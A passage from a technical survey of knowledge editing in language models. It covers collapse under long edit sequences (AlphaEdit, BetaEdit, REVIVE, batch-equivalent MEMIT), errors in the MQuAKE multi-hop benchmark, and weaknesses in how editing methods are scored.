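At 5,000 edits, all four models were near the no-preference level of 50%. GPT-J then recovered almost completely, which Suresh and Hariharan cannot explain. The 5,000-edit measurement is probably less reliable than the 10,000-edit one. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, in batches of 100, and got similar generalization (86.8%, against 89.7% in the reproduction) and specificity (60.8%, against 62.2%). GPT-J's scores on language tasks also declined only gradually in the reproduction,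 which is inconsistent with a collapse at 5,000 edits. A fault in the 5,000-edit evaluation would also explain why all four models scored within about one point of each other.

The damage to LLaMA3 is better established. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. After about 5,000 edits, its score dropped sharply on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe. Reading comprehension collapsed at around the same point, so the change in refusals may be part of a general breakdown. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that LLaMA3 lost its general abilities after 8,000 AlphaEdit edits.

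### Leakage and disrupted directions

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) traces AlphaEdit's decline to its approximate null space. With real text, C₀ usually has no eigenvalues of exactly zero, so every change disturbs the preserved outputs at least slightly. The paper calls this disturbance knowledge leakage and measures it as ‖(W₀ + Δ)K₀ − W₀K₀‖. Over 2,000 sequential edits to LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's.

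The BetaEdit method restores MEMIT's penalty on C₀ while keeping the projection. It also recomputes P every 1,000 edits to protect the keys of earlier edits. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3, made one at a time, BetaEdit had 73.2% efficacy and AlphaEdit had 0%. At 5,000 edits, removing either of BetaEdit's additions reduced efficacy on LLaMA3 from 89.0% to 0%, but changed efficacy on GPT-J by less than one percentage point.

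BetaEdit still depends on edits having distinct keys. When Liu and colleagues took keys from the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", efficacy fell to zero on all three models within 2,000 edits, even with a history term. Several edits about one subject could similarly interfere with one another, but CounterFact and zsRE hardly test this.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause of collapse in the weights themselves. Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple input–output mappings, each with a singular value that gives its strength:

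W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

LLaMA3 kept about 63% of its performance on four language tasks when its feed-forward matrices were reduced to their strongest singular directions, which accounted for 5% of the sum of their singular values. Adding random noise to the strongest directions did severe damage, while adding the same amount to the weakest had little effect. During 2,000 MEMIT edits, the strongest directions gradually rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to their original orientations, and the model's abilities collapsed over the same period.

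The proposed remedy, REVIVE, removes every part of an update that involves the strongest input or output directions. After 10,000 edits to LLaMA3, it raised MEMIT's efficacy from 62.3% to 95.6% and its specificity from 48.1% to 62.2%. These results support the spectral account, but REVIVE also limits how much the weights grow. In one GPT-J layer, the matrix norm rose from 106 to 20,947 under MEMIT and only to 163 with REVIVE. The experiment therefore does not show whether protecting those directions matters more than keeping the total change small.

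### Weight growth and the history term

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) analyses this growth directly and derives a sequential update that, at every step, gives the same weights as a single MEMIT batch.

For t facts with keys kᵢ and targets vᵢ, let rᵢ = vᵢ − W₀kᵢ be the residuals under the original weights, and let Aₜ = λC₀ + Σkᵢkᵢᵀ. MEMIT's batch solution is Δₜ = (Σrᵢkᵢᵀ)Aₜ⁻¹. A new fact with key k and residual r adds kkᵀ to Aₜ and rkᵀ to the other sum, so

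Δₜ₊₁Aₜ₊₁ = ΔₜAₜ + rkᵀ = Δₜ(Aₜ₊₁ − kkᵀ) + rkᵀ

Δₜ₊₁ = Δₜ + (r − Δₜk) kᵀAₜ₊₁⁻¹

Subtracting Δₜk accounts for what earlier edits already contribute to the new key's output. The bracket equals the target minus the current output, so MEMIT with a history term would make the same update if it used the same keys and targets. The batch-equivalent method takes its keys and targets from a saved copy of the original model. Editors that take them from the edited model can get larger and larger keys and residuals as the model deteriorates.

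Liu and colleagues prove upper limits on the size of the weights after t edits, assuming that keys and residuals stay bounded and that the keys cover all directions:

- Without a history term, each edit can add the same amount, so the limit grows in proportion to t.
- With a history term, the matrix that the formula inverts grows with every edit. The t-th edit can then add only about 1/t as much as the first, and the limit grows like log t.
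- With batch-equivalent updates, the limit does not grow with t.

For a single weight with C₀ = 1 and every key and residual equal to 1, the total change after 1,000 edits is 500 without a history term, 6.5 with one, and just under 1 with batch-equivalent updates. These are worst cases and do not guarantee that a model stays usable. In the experiments, MEMIT's weights grew dramatically at around 6,000 edits even with a history term. This is consistent with the logarithmic limit, which assumes bounded keys and residuals, because they no longer stay bounded near collapse.

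The experiments also help separate the effects of AlphaEdit's projection and its history term. When Liu and colleagues removed the history term and kept the projection, AlphaEdit failed within a few hundred edits. Adding RECT or PRUNE to this version postponed collapse by at most a few hundred more. With the history term, editing remained useful into the thousands of edits.

In the BetaEdit experiments, MEMIT was also given a history term. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, this version of MEMIT had 87.1% efficacy on LLaMA3 and 85.3% on Qwen3-4B, while AlphaEdit had zero on both. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit had 95.9% and MEMIT 74.5%. The history term therefore seems to account for most of AlphaEdit's ability to handle long sequences of edits, and on some models the projection may even reduce that ability. Projection does have its own benefits, since editing scores rose by 28% on average and general abilities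 by 43% when Fang and colleagues added it to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT, but their sequences were shorter and they edited in batches.

The collapse points are also hard to compare because batch sizes differed. In the November 2026 experiments, 10,000 edits meant 10,000 separate updates, whereas in the reproduction they meant 100 updates of 100 facts each. AlphaEdit could therefore fail on LLaMA3 after about 2,000 edits in the November experiments and still have 99% efficacy at 2,000 in the reproduction.

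MEMIT-BE, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT, lasted much longer. Its CounterFact results on Qwen3-8B (in %) were as follows:

| Edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |

These scores count an answer as correct only if it is the model's top prediction, as on zsRE, so unedited models also have low specificity. Liu and colleagues give no unedited score for Qwen3-8B, but the smaller Qwen3-4B scored about 14% in the BetaEdit experiments. If Qwen3-8B started near that level, it lost more than a third of its correct answers about neighbouring subjects, with roughly half of that loss in the first 1,000 edits. LLaMA3 did better. Its specificity was 20.8% after 10,000 edits with a batch-equivalent AlphaEdit, compared with 21.6% for methods that leave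 the weights unchanged.

The equivalence is exact only in theory, because rounding errors build up when each update starts from the previous one. On Qwen3-8B, this recursive version had 81.2% efficacy after 10,000 edits. Recomputing the total change from the stored sums at every step gave 91.3%, the same as a real batch. The reported time of 9 hours for 10,000 edits to LLaMA3, compared with 18 hours for AlphaEdit, is also for the recursive version.

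Exact equivalence also fails when the edited layers depend on each other. The main experiments gave each layer an independent objective, but under MEMIT's usual layer-by-layer scheme, the stored sums become outdated as the lower layers change. With that scheme, the sequential method had 89.7% efficacy after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, compared with 92.1% for a real batch. Recomputing each target from the current model raised the sequential method's efficacy to 93.8%. On zsRE, the same adjustment gave 98.3%, compared with 91.3% for the batch, so a sequential editor can do better than the batch solution it was designed to match.

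## Tests of whether edited models use the new fact (2023–2026)

The scores in the previous sections mostly come from prompts that state the edited fact or paraphrase it. But a new fact also has consequences. If the United Kingdom has a new prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change too. *MQuAKE* (2023), short for Multi-hop Question Answering for Knowledge Editing, was the first widely used test of such consequences. Researchers later questioned the usual scores by letting models write freely or adding "not" to the prompt.

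### Chains of facts in MQuAKE

Each MQuAKE question requires a chain of two to four facts. One item asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original chain runs from the film to Andrew Stanton, then to Pixar, then to Emeryville. Two edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing, so the correct answer is now Beijing. To reach it, the model must also supply the fact that Watt worked for the University of Glasgow, which is not one of the edits.

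MQuAKE builds its chains from Wikidata, using 37 common relations and well-known entities. It keeps only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact, so a wrong answer before editing usually means that the model failed to combine facts it knew. The counterfactual dataset, MQuAKE-CF, has 9,218 items with invented changes like those above, and most studies use a subset of 3,000. A second dataset, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 items with real changes, found by comparing Wikidata snapshots from April 2021 and April 2023.

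GPT-3.5 wrote three phrasings of each question, and a model passes if it answers any one of them correctly. Even under this lenient rule, GPT-J did badly after editing (in %):

| | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop accuracy | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

Original answers count as correct in the first row, and new answers count as correct in the other two. In the last column, the model is prompted to write out its intermediate steps.

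A score of 7% may not reflect any use of the edits. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, also scored an unedited GPT-J against the new answers, and it got 7.7% of them right by accident. They used an earlier version of the 3,000 items, but the comparison suggests that ROME and MEMIT added almost nothing when the model had to answer directly. Writing out the steps did help, since with chain of thought ROME scored 19.9% on the new answers and the unedited model scored 6.8%. Once the model has written "James Watt", the next step is an ordinary question about a named subject.

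### MeLLo's outside memory

The MQuAKE paper also proposed MeLLo, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores each edited fact as a sentence in an external memory. A prompt has the model answer the question in steps. At each step, the model writes a subquestion and a tentative answer, and a retriever fetches the stored sentence closest to the subquestion. If the sentence contradicts the tentative answer, the model adopts the stored fact before moving on to the next subquestion.

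With Vicuna-7B, MeLLo answered 20.3% of the counterfactual questions when the memory held one item's edits, and 10.2% when it held the edits of all 3,000. On the real changes, its score fell from 84.4% to 51.3% as more edits were added to memory. Retrieval is a weak point. In one example from Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, MeLLo retrieves an edited fact about the head of CBS Corporation for a subquestion about who runs Twitter. Their method, GWalk, stores edits as a graph of subjects and relations, and looks up the subject before the relation. On their repaired 3,000 items, with all edits in memory, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 66.7% with GWalk and 23.1% with MeLLo.

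These results show that a model can use a new fact in multi-step reasoning when the fact is in its prompt, so poor reasoning ability can't fully explain why weight edits fail. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the fact is stored, because MeLLo also breaks the question into parts. ROME's gain from chain of thought suggests that breaking up the question would help a weight-edited model too.

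### Errors in the benchmark

Some of MQuAKE's expected answers were wrong when many items were edited together. One item changes Helsinki's official language from Finnish to Black Speech, a language invented by J. R. R. Tolkien. Another changes the creator of Finnish to William Shakespeare, then asks who created the official language of the city where the games company Housemarque is based, which is Helsinki. The expected answer is Shakespeare, which is right only if Helsinki's official language is still Finnish. A model that correctly applied both items' edits would answer Tolkien and be marked wrong.

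Zhong and colleagues counted the items with this problem in the 3,000-item subset. They found none when the edits came from one item at a time, but 14 among 100 items, 265 among 1,000 and 998 among all 3,000. The ROME and MEMIT results above come from editing each item separately, so these conflicts did not affect them. The MQuAKE team released a corrected subset in September 2024, and the main result hardly changed from the 2023 version of *MQuAKE*, in which ROME lowered GPT-J's score from 43.4% to 7.6%.

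The errors affected a third of the benchmark's answers and lowered the scores of good methods the most. With all 3,000 items edited, removing the conflicts raised GWalk's score with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 39.6% to 71.4%. With 1,000 edits, MeLLo, a weaker method, scored between 14% and 15% with Vicuna-7B on the original, corrected and remastered versions.

The correction is also incomplete. In 672 of the original 3,000 items, all three phrasings leave out a step. One item should ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer but asks about Mohler's own. The corrected subset still has 633 such items, which affect every setting, including single edits. The subset also has fewer four-step questions (729 instead of 1,000), so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Both versions remain in use, and *CaKE* (2025) tests AlphaEdit, ROME and MEMIT on each.

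For memory-based methods, Zhong and colleagues resolve the conflicts by hiding the conflicting edits whenever a question needs the old fact. This doesn't work for edits already written into weights, so Zhong and colleagues also selected 6,334 items that don't contradict one another. ROME scored below 1% on this set with all three models they tried, even when they edited only 100 items. The score includes questions about unedited facts, so ROME had probably broken the models, and the result is better evidence of that than of a failure to reason.

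### Why an early edit can be missing from a later step

Whether an edited model uses the new fact depends heavily on where that fact falls in the chain of reasoning. Suppose an edit changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. When the model is asked "What is the capital of Spain?", the edit takes effect as it processes the word "Spain". The question "What is the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship?" doesn't contain that word, so the model has to work out the country first. By then, its computation has already passed the early layers that contain the edit.

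Zhang and colleagues looked for this sequence inside GPT-J by converting the vectors at the prompt's last token into word predictions, layer by layer. In two-step questions, the unnamed subject ("Spain") was strongest in layers 15–17 and the answer in layers 21–24. Suppressing the subject in the feed-forward outputs of layers 17–21 made the answer less likely, so those layers seem to do the second lookup. They come after the layers that MEMIT edits in GPT-J, which are 3–8.

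GPT-J edited with PMET, the MEMIT variant with larger updates, answered 64.3% of two-step questions correctly when the edited fact came first in the chain, but only 2.9% when it came second. The paper's own method, IFMET, runs PMET twice. The first pass edits early layers with the usual prompt, and the second edits deeper layers with a two-step prompt that leads to the subject without naming it. With chain of thought, IFMET scored 31.0% on the 3,000 items and PMET scored 17.0%. In a separate ablation, IFMET scored 28.4%, compared with 17.7% using ordinary prompts in the deeper layers and 15.1% using two-step prompts in early layers, so the method needs both the deeper edits and the two-step prompts.

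The gain probably overstates how well IFMET would handle unfamiliar questions, because Zhang and colleagues built the two-step prompts from MQuAKE's own facts. Some of the chains used for editing may therefore also have appeared in the test.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tried a simpler remedy in January 2026. They used ROME to write the same fact into several layers of GPT-J, and tested it on 599 two-step questions and 100 CounterFact records:

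| Layers edited | Two-step accuracy, edit in first step (%) | Edit in second step (%) | CounterFact specificity (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 | 620.9 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 | 543.2 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 50.8 | 461.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 | 289.8 |

The single-layer rows fit Zhang's account, since the early edit works better for first steps and the late edit for second steps. Late edits are also more likely to miss a paraphrase, because the keys for two phrasings of the same prompt had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at layer 5 and 0.50 at layer 25.

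Six copies of the fact raised average two-step accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%, but all of the gain came from questions with the edit in the second step, where the edited answer is also the correct final answer. A model that outputs "Hartford" too readily would get these questions right without any reasoning, and the specificity of 17% suggests that this model did output the new answer too readily. When the edit was in the first step, the model often stopped at the new intermediate answer. He et al. estimate that this blocked 30% of otherwise correct answers with one edited layer and 56% with six.

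### EasyEdit and its common scores

Many of these comparisons depend on shared software such as EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit from Zhejiang University that first appeared in 2023. EasyEdit gives different editing methods a common interface. A user chooses a model and a method and supplies the prompt, the subject and the new answer, and the toolkit makes the edit and computes the scores. It covers locate-then-edit methods such as ROME and MEMIT, fine-tuning, MEND (which trains a second network to produce weight changes), and methods such as GRACE and WISE that add memory modules to the model.

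Its standard scores are reliability (also called efficacy), generalization, locality and portability. Portability measures whether the model can apply the new fact in further reasoning, so it comes closest to what MQuAKE tests.

A shared toolkit makes comparisons fairer, but any error in it affects every study that uses it. In November 2024, the developers fixed bugs in the ROME and MEMIT code and revised a results table in their survey of the field. In March 2025, they added an evaluation based on ordinary text generation, described below. EasyEdit2, released in April 2025, extends the project to steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs without changing its weights. It can adjust sentiment or personality as well as facts.

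### Scoring answers that the model writes itself

EasyEdit's original scores used teacher forcing, in which the evaluator feeds the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model predicts "Conrad" after the evaluator supplies "Wilhelm", so an early mistake can't lead to later ones. The evaluator also stopped the model at the length of the correct answer, so anything it would have written next didn't affect the score.

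*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on questions that Llama-2-7B-chat had originally got wrong. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%, but the average in a more realistic test was 38.5%. GRACE (1.2%) and WISE (21.6%) lowered the average, while ROME (in its corrected form) scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

Teacher forcing accounts for only part of the drop, because the new test changed four things. Experiments on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 questions make it possible to add the changes one by one (reliability in %):

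| | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| + task instructions in the prompt | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 |
| + ordinary generation, no teacher forcing | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| + another model judges the whole answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 |
| + the model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 |

For all three methods, the largest loss came from letting the model decide when to stop. The size of each loss depends on the order in which the changes were made, but this change had an even larger effect without task instructions, where it cut ROME's score from 95.4% to 47.8%.

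Some of these failures are more serious than others. One model gave the right name and then kept repeating it, which a developer might fix with a better stopping rule. Another correctly answered that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st", but then contradicted itself by adding "ends at noon on April 2nd". It had learned to begin with the target words but not what they meant in the sentence.

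Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one at a time. Models edited this way with ROME or MEMIT correctly answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions, across the three models tested. Fine-tuning averaged 40.5%, though it too destroyed most unrelated answers. MEMIT did best with all 1,000 facts in a single batch, but stayed below 30%. AlphaEdit was not among the six methods tested.

### Negation, true-or-false questions and locality

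Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, ask whether an edited model has learned a fact or only a link between two words. One CounterFact record changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. After the edit, a model correctly continues "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it also tends to say "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They tested nine editing methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and all nine failed on negated prompts like this on all four datasets.

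The second test uses a true-or-false question about the same fact, such as whether it is true that "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English". All the methods scored much lower on it than on the usual prompts. Random guessing would get half of these questions right, and a model that tends to answer "false" could do worse, so a low score can also reflect that bias.

Liu and colleagues compare the edits to adversarial attacks, which find small changes that force a particular output without changing the meaning. There is also a more direct explanation for methods that take their key from the subject. The model processes text from left to right, so its vector at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The edit therefore changes that vector towards "English" in the same way in both cases, and only later processing can reverse the effect. The search for the target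 value does not reward this reversal. Unedited language models also handle negation poorly, so the fairest comparison is with the same model's answers to negated prompts about facts it learned in training.

Locality scores have a similar weakness, because they depend heavily on which unrelated questions the test includes. With six edited layers, He's GPT-J still answered 88.3% of MQuAKE's questions about the new answer, such as which country the Eiffel Tower is in after an edit made it the world's tallest building. Specificity was only 17.0% on CounterFact, whose questions are about other subjects that share the old answer. The two tests count answers differently, but the gap is so large that either score alone would misrepresent the damage.

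A method can also get a perfect locality score because its edits rarely take effect. In Yang's sequential test, GRACE kept locality at 100% on all three models, but they answered only about 2% of the edited questions correctly. MQuAKE's original protocol includes only questions that involve an edit, so it misses errors on unedited questions. Zhong and colleagues therefore score edited and unedited questions separately, which exposes errors like one MeLLo made on a question about the Indian film *Premam*. It retrieved an edited fact that Carnatic music comes from Poland and named Poland's capital instead of India's.
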